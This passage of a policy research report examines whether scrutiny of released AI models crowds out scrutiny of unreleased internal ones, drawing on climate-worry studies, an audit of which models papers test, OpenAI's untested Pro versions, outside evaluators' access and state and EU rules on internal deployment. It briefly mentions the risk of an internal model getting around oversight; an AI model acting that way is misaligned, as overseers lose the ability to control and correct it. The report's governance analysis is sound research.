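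A smaller fall in worry about climate change did occur in Norway, where Gregersen and colleagues compared the answers of 7,998 people in January 2020 and January 2021. Among everyone who answered in each year, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.08 standard deviations. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant change. If people had a finite pool of worry, those more worried about catching the virus should have shown a larger decline, but Gregersen and colleagues found no such link. But Norwegians were not very worried about infection to begin with, so any effect may have been too small to detect.

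### Studies that found displacement

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, reached the opposite conclusion from Evensen and colleagues in the same country and over an overlapping period. The paper compared responses from November 2019 and June 2020 in the British Election Study, a large panel survey. Respondents rated whether protecting the environment or economic growth should have priority, on a scale from 0 (economy) to 10 (environment). The average answer moved about a quarter of a point toward the economy. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

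The results probably differ because the questions did. Evensen and colleagues asked how serious climate change was, and a person can call any number of problems serious. Beiser-McGrath's respondents had to name the most important issue, so if more people name the pandemic, fewer can name anything else, even if they worry about other issues as much as before. His results for the environment and the economy varied with people's own finances, and the shift toward the economy was strong among those newly worried about their living costs.

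Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, found signs of both displacement and its opposite. In April 2020 they randomly assigned 3,203 Americans to a short survey about either COVID-19 or climate change. At the end of both surveys, a total of 800 people saw the same list of six kinds of research and ticked any they wanted the government to fund. People chose an average of 1.00 of the three climate items after the climate survey, compared with 0.61 after the COVID-19 survey. They chose an average of 1.72 pandemic items after the COVID-19 survey, compared with 1.45 after the climate survey.

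A few minutes thinking about one threat therefore changed what people wanted to fund, even though they could tick as many items as they liked. But no group took a neutral survey, so the COVID-19 questions may have lowered support for climate research, or the climate questions may have raised it. People who supported more research on one threat also tended to support more on the other, with a correlation of about 0.41.

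The tone of Twitter posts is also consistent with the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyzed nearly 24 million posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. The posts expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, even after the analysis controlled for news coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But posts measure worry only indirectly. If the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate posts would sound calmer even if no one had become less worried about climate change.

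### Attention moves more easily than worry

Most direct measures of attention fell sharply. Evensen and colleagues collected almost 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Meanwhile, their survey respondents reported about as much concern as before.

A topic's share of posts can fall even if nobody posts less about it, because posts about a new topic raise the total. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, which counted links shared on Facebook in the United States. In spring 2020, the typical daily share of links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05%, and the number of climate links also fell. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) similarly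 found that days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths had fewer Twitter posts about climate change.

Evidence from internet searches is less consistent. University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reported that Google searches on environmental topics had fallen to new lows by that summer. But *COVID-19 Changes Public Awareness about Food Sustainability and Dietary Patterns* cites a study by Rousseau and Deschacht of searches in twenty European countries, which found that the pandemic had no effect on public awareness of issues such as climate change.

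Attention may be more limited than worry because it takes time. A person can stay worried about climate change all day without doing anything about it, but cannot read two articles at once. Scrutiny also takes time, so it is more like attention than worry. A survey showing that the public worries about both released and unreleased models would therefore not show that both get enough scrutiny.

Early results from Sisco and colleagues suggest that displacement isn't inevitable. On days when people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic directly affected. Unreleased AI models are closely related to released ones, and many later become public, so news about a released model might similarly draw attention to its unreleased successor.

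Spisak and colleagues also found that climate links on Facebook briefly recovered in autumn 2020, during record wildfires and droughts. A threat can regain attention when it produces visible events. Unreleased models rarely produce visible events, because outsiders usually learn what happens inside a company only if the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

### Public concern about unreleased models

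Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3 thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened. Across the three experiments, people were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations' summary of the same title cites evidence that concern rises when AI risk involves something close at hand, such as disruption to jobs. This suggests that it will be hard to keep the public interested in unreleased models, because people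 outside the company have not used them. Campaigners might have more success by explaining how the models could affect people's work after release.

None of these studies measures concern about unreleased models. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, from support for a petition to beliefs about AI's power, but none distinguishes models the public can use from those companies keep internal. A general question about whether AI worries people has the same problem, because someone who answers yes may be thinking of a chatbot, a future superintelligence or both.

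In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could show one group a report of a fault in a public chatbot and another group a neutral article, then ask both how concerned they are about unreleased models that companies use internally. A third group could read about a fault in an unreleased model, to test for displacement in the other direction. Researchers could also ask each group to divide a fixed inspection budget between the two kinds of model, to see whether priorities change even when concern doesn't.

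The July 2026 incidents involving unreleased models offer a natural experiment on attention. Researchers could compare news stories and searches about released and unreleased models in the weeks before and after. If interest in unreleased models rose while interest in released ones fell, that would suggest the two compete for attention. If both rose, the incidents more likely increased attention to AI as a whole. Researchers would need to count stories as well as shares, as Spisak and colleagues did, and track them for months, since a brief spike would be weak evidence of lasting scrutiny.

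### From opinion to budgets

Public concern can affect what governments do, but not reliably. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* cites research showing that governments are more likely to adopt strong climate policies when they believe that citizens care. It also notes that gun control, immigration and climate change have regularly attracted attention in the United States with little or no change in policy.

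Institutions can also drop a subject quickly. According to the same article, a United Nations conference in 1972 called for the environment to dominate the political agenda in the coming years. An economic crisis that began in 1973 pushed the subject aside, and it returned to the global agenda only in 1987, with the UN's Brundtland report. In 2020 Bostrom and colleagues wrote that governments had begun to cut their budgets for climate change and other global risks as the pandemic's economic costs became clear. They mention the cuts as background and don't measure them, but if they are right, governments were cutting these budgets in a period when most surveys found that worry had held steady.

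The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction for AI. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that concern about one risk does not distract individuals from another, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

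The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the LessWrong essay, distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby for policy. He once believed the distraction argument but now thinks neither kind of distraction has occurred. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

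The essay disputes this, arguing that association with AI ethics has damaged the case for action on existential risk, to the point that the word "safety" had become anathema to the US administration and to many in Congress. If so, concern about present harms can hinder oversight of stronger systems even when there is enough attention for both, because politicians who reject one cause also reject the other. Both sides offer political judgments without counting bills, officials or money.

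Public opinion has even less bearing on the decisions that matter inside AI companies. Their safety staff already know about the unreleased models, and managers decide how to divide the staff's time. That decision is more like Beiser-McGrath's forced choice between the environment and the economy than a question about how much someone worries. A manager may be deeply concerned about an internal model and still assign the team to an imminent launch. Staffing records from before and after the launch, unlike an opinion poll, would show whether work on the internal model suffered.

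## Audits of papers and release documents: which models and versions get tested

Outsiders can read an AI company's system cards and academic papers about its models, but they can't inspect its staffing records. Several research groups have reviewed such cards and papers to find out which models and versions people test, and how much access the testers have.

### The Frontier Lag audit

The largest of these counts covers academic papers that test language models. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records that matched their keywords. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify the models each paper tested from its title and abstract, and checked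 its output against a sample they had labeled themselves.

The study measured capability on Epoch AI's original index, not Anthropic's version of it. For each paper, it calculated the gap between the best model available to the public at the time of the test and the best model in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which this could be calculated. About 17% of the papers tested the best public model of the time, and nearly all the rest tested something weaker.

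For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 5 points match a doubling in task length, so the best public model could handle tasks about four times as long as the median paper's model could. The top public score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the gap between the best public model and the median paper's model is roughly ten months of progress.

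The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third as fast as the frontier advanced. Researchers did move to newer models, but too slowly to keep up. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those published in 2024 and 14.01 for later ones. The gap may have dipped in 2024 because GPT-4, which papers tested most often that year, stayed close to the frontier for so long.

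Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with two other measures of capability, one of which uses people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On both, the median paper was behind the frontier and the gap was widening. They also cite Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who studied 11,628 records of medical research, measured the models' age instead of their capability, and also found a growing lag.

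### Two estimates of the gap

The figure of 10.45 points depends heavily on when each test took place, because the frontier keeps rising. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the relevant information from the full text of 4,757 papers, but only 18.4% of these gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

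| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. Judging by the table, this may be because researchers typically ran their tests about a year before publication. If so, the median for all papers would also be close to 3.52, and the 180-day assumption would have made the gap look much too large.

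The two figures also describe different papers. In medicine, 28% of the papers with usable full text gave a test date, compared with 5% in coding. Papers with accessible full text were also more likely to be from 2023 or 2024 and less likely to be from 2026, and the gap varied widely between those years. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much of the difference between the figures comes from the dates and how much from the mix of papers. The smaller figure uses better dates, but the larger one covers 17 times as many papers.

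The median gap depends nearly as much on how the audit treats the many cases where researchers report only that they tested "ChatGPT," a product that has run on many models. The audit counts this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, an old and weak model. If these researchers had instead used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap would be only 2.21 points. Excluding every paper with such a mention gives a median of 7.49 points. The full text of 189 of these papers identified the OpenAI model used. The audit's default had overstated the gap in 119 of them and was correct for the other 70, but correcting all 189 left the overall median unchanged.

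The median paper is behind the public frontier under all of these assumptions, so the existence of the gap is well established. Its size is less certain, and any estimate from 2 to 15 points is defensible.

### Time lag, tier lag and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. *Time lag* means that newer models had overtaken the tested one by the time of the test. *Tier lag* means that researchers tested a smaller or cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. This counts only if the two models came out within 90 days of each other. *Unreported settings* are details that affect a model's performance but that researchers leave out of their paper, such as whether the model could use tools or reason at length before answering.

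The evidence on tier lag is the weakest. Among the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling was available, the median difference between the siblings was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of those papers involve a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, would put the pair just outside the 90-day limit and reduce the median to 8.54. The median also can't be negative, because the calculation includes only papers where a stronger sibling exists. On one of the two alternative measures of capability, the median tier lag is zero.

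The results on settings are clearer because they don't require guessing dates. Among papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was turned on. Only 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether a model that could use tools had access to them. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied.

These omissions can hide large differences in performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by starting with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and applying nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools, which reduce it to 9.9%. Six of the downgrades are estimates, and the other three also involve a switch to an older model, so the example doesn't measure the effect of settings alone.

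In all five fields the audit compares, the median paper was behind the frontier and the gap was growing. The median gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63, with medicine, law and coding in between. Among papers with usable full text, none of the 705 in education or the 84 in law gave every applicable setting, compared with 1.28% in medicine, 2.16% in scientific reasoning and 2.42% in coding.

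The median gap was also larger in journals (12.63 points) than in preprints (2.91), which researchers post online without waiting for a journal to accept them. Some of this difference may come from the assumed 180 days, which is probably too short for slow journals and too long for preprints. That would inflate the gap for journals and shrink it for preprints.

### What the lag implies for stronger models

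The frontier in this audit includes only public models, so unreleased models are even further from what academics test. The audit doesn't measure how much further, and Anthropic's average internal lead of about 5 points can't simply be added because it is measured on a different index. Gringras and Salahshoor also excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, so we can't tell from their data whether such work is becoming more or less common.

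The audit doesn't establish why researchers chose the models they did. Publication delays, the cost of using the newest models and lack of access could each explain part of the gap between the models tested and the newest ones available, but the audit doesn't estimate how much. The reason matters for whether work on weaker models displaces work on stronger ones. A hospital researcher who used a free version of ChatGPT because the grant didn't cover anything better might have tested nothing if that version hadn't existed. A researcher who could afford the newest model but stayed with an old one, perhaps to compare results with earlier papers, used time that could have gone to a stronger public model.

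Work on older models could also reduce scrutiny of stronger ones by giving false reassurance. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. Someone who reads that AI fails at medical diagnosis may see less need to examine the newest systems. But their audit didn't measure what readers conclude. If old models were making AI look worse than it is, one would also expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and the audit found no clear sign of this.

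Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model and settings a paper used. The checklist would help readers see how old a result is, but it wouldn't by itself lead anyone to test a stronger model. They also suggest that funders pay for access to newer models, which is more likely to have that effect.

### Research that has moved away from deployed systems

A different count suggests that deployed systems get too little attention. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research and sorted these by topic.

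Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly concern a model before deployment. Work on bias, which appears when people use a model for purposes such as hiring or medical triage, came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely heavily on both.

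Gringras and Salahshoor's Frontier Lag audit and the study by Strauss and colleagues seem to disagree because they count different things. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by topic, not by the model tested. A paper on alignment may use a small public model, and a paper on medical advice may use the newest one, so a shift toward pre-deployment research is not the same as a shift toward stronger or unreleased models. The Frontier Lag audit also includes many papers by doctors and educators trying out a product, while Strauss and colleagues looked only at leading AI companies and universities.

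Strauss and colleagues see the opposite displacement, in which deployed systems are neglected. They attribute this neglect to commercial incentives and to a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. In the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), they write that attention to deployment has waned as these priorities "have taken precedence." Their evidence is the pattern of research topics and a history of the field. They didn't test whether a company that did less alignment research would have done more research on misinformation.

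Counts of papers also miss research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be withholding work for competitive reasons. If companies are less willing to publish research on their newest models than on older ones, a count of papers will make the newest models look more neglected than they are.

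### The Pro versions of OpenAI's models

Release documents can also cover only some versions of a model. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version meant for the hardest tasks. Pro was probably the best publicly available system for expert-level questions and finding information on the web. The system card covered only Thinking, and OpenAI published no separate safety tests of Pro.

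The practice went back at least to o3-pro, and OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 without separate safety results. Two researchers noticed the missing results after accidentally running a set of biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. They saw considerably higher scores, looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare, and found none. They estimate that for about two months, until Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the best public model for biology tasks with potential for misuse had no published safety tests.

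When OpenAI released o3-pro, it wrote that the system "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to o3's system card. In the GPT-5 system card, it explained that the Pro version is GPT-5 Thinking with a setting that uses more computing power, in parallel, on each question. OpenAI did not repeat the tests for Pro because it considered the Thinking results "strong proxies".

The one exception was biology, where OpenAI ran its tests on the Pro version as well. It did so because extra computing power can raise scores on some tests, and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the level at which OpenAI classifies a model's biological capabilities as "High." This is consistent with Greenblatt's condition that one model's results can stand in for another's only if there is a safety margin.

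Another argument in OpenAI's favor is that customers with API access to Thinking can ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer, which is fairly close to what Pro does. If Thinking is safe to release even when used this way, Pro adds little new danger. But to support that conclusion, someone must have tested Thinking this way. The test would be simple to run and would show how much the extra computing power adds.

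Critics have objected to both the missing results and the lack of explanation. After the release of o3-pro, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that a system card, as its name implies, should cover more than the underlying model. If OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, or because other launches were coming and it had better uses for its time, Brundage thought it should "just say that." Zvi said Pro's results would presumably differ from those in the card and wanted to see them on the same charts.

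The researchers who raised the issue again in 2026 think it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro poses a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters also apply to it. They worry about the precedent, and that outsiders who rely on system cards underestimate how capable the best public systems are. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results.

The GPT-5 card is unusual because it includes OpenAI's stated reason for not repeating most tests on the stronger version, Pro, which was that it had already tested the weaker one. This fits the definition of crowding out, applied to two versions of one model. OpenAI also claimed spillover, since it held that the same results were informative about both versions. How much scrutiny Pro lost depends on how well the weaker version's results represent it, which is hard to know without testing Pro. If Brundage guessed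 right about coming launches, a shortage of time also contributed, but OpenAI didn't give that as a reason.

More recent cards cover more than one system. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and within a month added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra. The appendix on dots is a step toward what Brundage wanted, because it separately documents a system built on an already tested model. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying customers would also get a Pro version of Astra. The card's opening overview presents its findings for Astra as a whole and doesn't list separate ones for Pro.

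The Astra card also has a short section on internal use, which describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. Release documents can therefore cover the period before release, but OpenAI published this account only on the day of release.

### The case for testing the most capable version

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that a company could test every version it sells and still not know the most its model can do. He wants companies to train a version of the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, and then test that version. If they test only the general-purpose model, he says, they will underestimate the risk, because someone who stole the model or had permission to train it further could bring out abilities that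 the standard tests missed.

When Adler wrote, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and he found limited evidence in its public reports that it was doing so. One commenter, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled telling colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless they eventually included this kind of training. Everyone agreed that it would come in time, but almost three years later the commenter was surprised and sad that it was still not the norm.

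Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist when the company releases it, because customers later build software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. This can improve its capabilities as much as further training does. The objection is a good one against any promise to test the most capable version possible, but it is weaker against a demand that companies test the versions they already have. According to a reply in the same discussion, companies sometimes already have versions specialized for a particular field, which may outperform the general one there, and they don't seem to test these either.

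Adler's proposal differs from the dispute over Pro because the version to be tested may never be for sale and might exist only during the test. A rule covering every product a company releases would therefore not require that test.

Versions of a model can also differ in their safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, so testing the protected version reveals little about what the model can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test each model without its safeguards to measure its capabilities, and with them to see how well the safeguards work. A company may need both results to decide how to release a model. For example, if a model has dangerous abilities without safeguards but reliably refuses to use them with safeguards, the company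 might offer it through a monitored service but shouldn't let people download its weights.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported testing a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested a version that seldom refused requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it didn't report how well the released version's safeguards worked. Google tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence.

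This review dates from early 2025, and practice has changed somewhat since. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports its main tests of harmful requests on the model without "system-level" safeguards such as filters, and some results with an extra safeguard switched on. But the model tested had still been trained to refuse requests, so the results don't show what it could do if it never refused.

### What outside evaluators get to test

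Bowen and colleagues found that two outside evaluators, METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, primarily tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get any other version. These evaluators have less stake in a good result than the developers do, but testing with safeguards on made them less likely to find dangerous abilities.

A year later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported some improvement, including longer test periods and permission to read a model's written reasoning. But it concluded that outside evaluators still got inconsistent access, "days rather than weeks" to do the work, and little information about the model, much of which they couldn't verify. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5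 before its release.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can say precisely what an evaluation involved. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal information about how the company built it. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the information about how the company built it is substantial. At the highest level, they can examine all of the model's internals and train their own variants, and the information is comprehensive. Only the highest level would let an outside evaluator run the kind of test Adler wants.

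They suggest that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update, the middle one for a large rise in capability, and the highest for a model far beyond its predecessors. The strongest models would then get the closest outside examination. But like other release requirements, this scheme doesn't cover models that a company never intends to release.

An evaluator with more access could leak commercial secrets or, if given a version of the model that never refuses, misuse it. The company's staff also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and a single contact person. But supervision takes time from people who might otherwise examine an internal model. A longer outside evaluation of a model about to be released could therefore crowd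 out some scrutiny of its successor, even as it produces methods that would help test that successor. Nobody has published figures on how many staff hours these evaluations take.

Readers often can't tell what access an evaluator had. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by companies and outside groups. For each of nine aspects, they gave a report 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account. On average, the reports scored 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 contained nothing on access, and none had a full account. The reports averaged 0.15 for describing how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators.

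These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the evaluations. An evaluator who fully described very poor access would score higher (2) than one who had excellent access but didn't describe it (0). Low scores still make it harder to count how often outsiders test the strongest version of a model, because many reports omit the necessary information.

### From coverage to cause

These documents show that academics mostly test models weaker than the best public ones, and that companies have released strong versions without publishing separate tests of them. They are less reliable on what companies have tested, because a company may have run a test without publishing the result. They also seldom show what the testers would have done otherwise.

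More counting won't show whether testing older models crowds out testing of newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they acknowledge that if the gap has changed by then, a separate study would be needed to explain why. A company could test for crowding out by giving free use of an older model to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who apply for it. If that half then tested the newest public models less than the other half did, the older model would have crowded out the newer ones. If both halves tested the newest models equally, the extra work on the older model would have taken time from something else.

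## Legal texts: what event starts a duty to test or report

In AI law, duties to test or report often start when a model is released. Under California law, for example, a large AI company must publish a summary of its risk assessments for a frontier model by the day of release. It does not have to publish one when its own staff start using the model, which may be weeks or months earlier. Tying duties to release would be a sign of crowding out if regulating public models took up the time or political support that a broader law needed, but lawmakers may have copied the approach from laws on other products.

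*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds that all four leave unclear which internal uses they cover, have companies assess systems at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and leave regulators without the information to check.

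### The duties and their triggers

The table lists the main duties. The California entries follow AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU and federal entries rely mainly on Kwon and Casper.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must provide | To whom | Deadline |
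|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Placing a model on the market | Detailed Model Report | EU AI Office | On placing it on the market, with updates after major changes |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident at any stage | Incident report | EU regulators | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California SB 53 | Release | Transparency report | The public | By release |
| California SB 53 | Calendar | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets |
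| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, releasing or operating a model in the state | Statement identifying the company | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years |
| New York RAISE Act | Release | Transparency report | The public | By release |
| New York RAISE Act | Calendar | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same office | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
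| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Incident report | Same office | 72 hours |
| Proposed federal act | Request from officials | Code, training data and model weights | Department of Energy | On request |
| Proposed federal act | Release | Compliance with the evaluation program | Department of Energy | Before release |

The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to send summaries on internal use. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, the company must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

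SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Code binds only the companies that signed it. The federal act was still a bill when Kwon and Casper wrote.

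These are mostly duties to report, not to test. Both state laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and to follow it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for that framework.

### Which internal uses count

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year, and have an outside evaluator test it, without having to publish a transparency report. The RAISE Act uses the same definition.

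Both laws cover internal use separately. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally." Neither law defines "extensively," and Kwon and Casper object that the word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or how far they rely on it.

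This ambiguity matters less than their account suggests, because "extensively" appears only in the provision on that decision. The quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent. But the company must send a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send, unless its own framework had promised an assessment.

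The EU's rules are harder to interpret because the AI Act treats a *model* differently from a *system*, which is a model together with the software and tools around it. A company's duties for a system can begin when it puts the system into service, including for its "own use." Its duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most working internal models, because staff rarely use a bare model without tools.

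However, the same recital excludes a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research assistant fits this exclusion, but a regulator could reply that a model that writes much of the next product's code is essential to that product. Recitals guide courts but aren't binding, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. They are more confident that the Act's exemption for scientific research doesn't cover using AI to speed up commercial model development.

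The proposed federal act has the clearest gap. It would require any developer of an advanced model to hand over materials on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer." Kwon and Casper read this as leaving no way to enforce the act against a company that never releases its model.

### Systems that change between reports

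Staff can retrain an internal system on the company's code, give it new tools or connect it to other models at any time, because it doesn't need to stay stable for customers. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to prompt a new assessment.

They describe the state laws as combining fixed reports with triggers that each company defines, because a company's framework must say when a changed model needs new disclosures. But in both laws, those disclosures are the transparency reports due at release. A company doesn't have to report changes made to an internal model between summaries unless they lead to an incident.

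The summaries also don't have to be quarterly. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

Even a three-month reporting interval can miss a model's whole period of internal use. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. A company that filed a summary on February 23 would not have to file another until late May, more than six weeks after the announcement. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment test before making the model widely available to staff, but neither state law requires a test at that point.

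The EU's Code ties the duty to report more directly to change. A company that has signed it must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its case that the model is safe. The Code's examples of such changes include new tools and more computing power per task. But the company decides what is material, and it can judge many small changes harmless one by one without considering their combined effect.

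### What regulators can find out

Officials learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company tells them. For an internal model, they depend mostly on the company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials can demand information only from companies the law covers, but need some of that information to know which companies it covers. The federal bill would give officials unusually deep access by letting them demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed.

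New York's law partly solves this because it has the earliest trigger. A large developer must register before it develops a frontier model in the state. The registration statement names the company, its owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to list the company's models.

In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. The report must cover how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Regulators can therefore learn something about how the company builds the model's successors, but only after it has used the model in that work.

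Under both state laws, officials receive summaries, not the test results behind them, and the public has no right to see either. The laws require officials to review incident reports, but their reporting sections don't require them to review the summaries. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature and the governor, but doesn't list the summaries. New York's office can share the summaries with other agencies.

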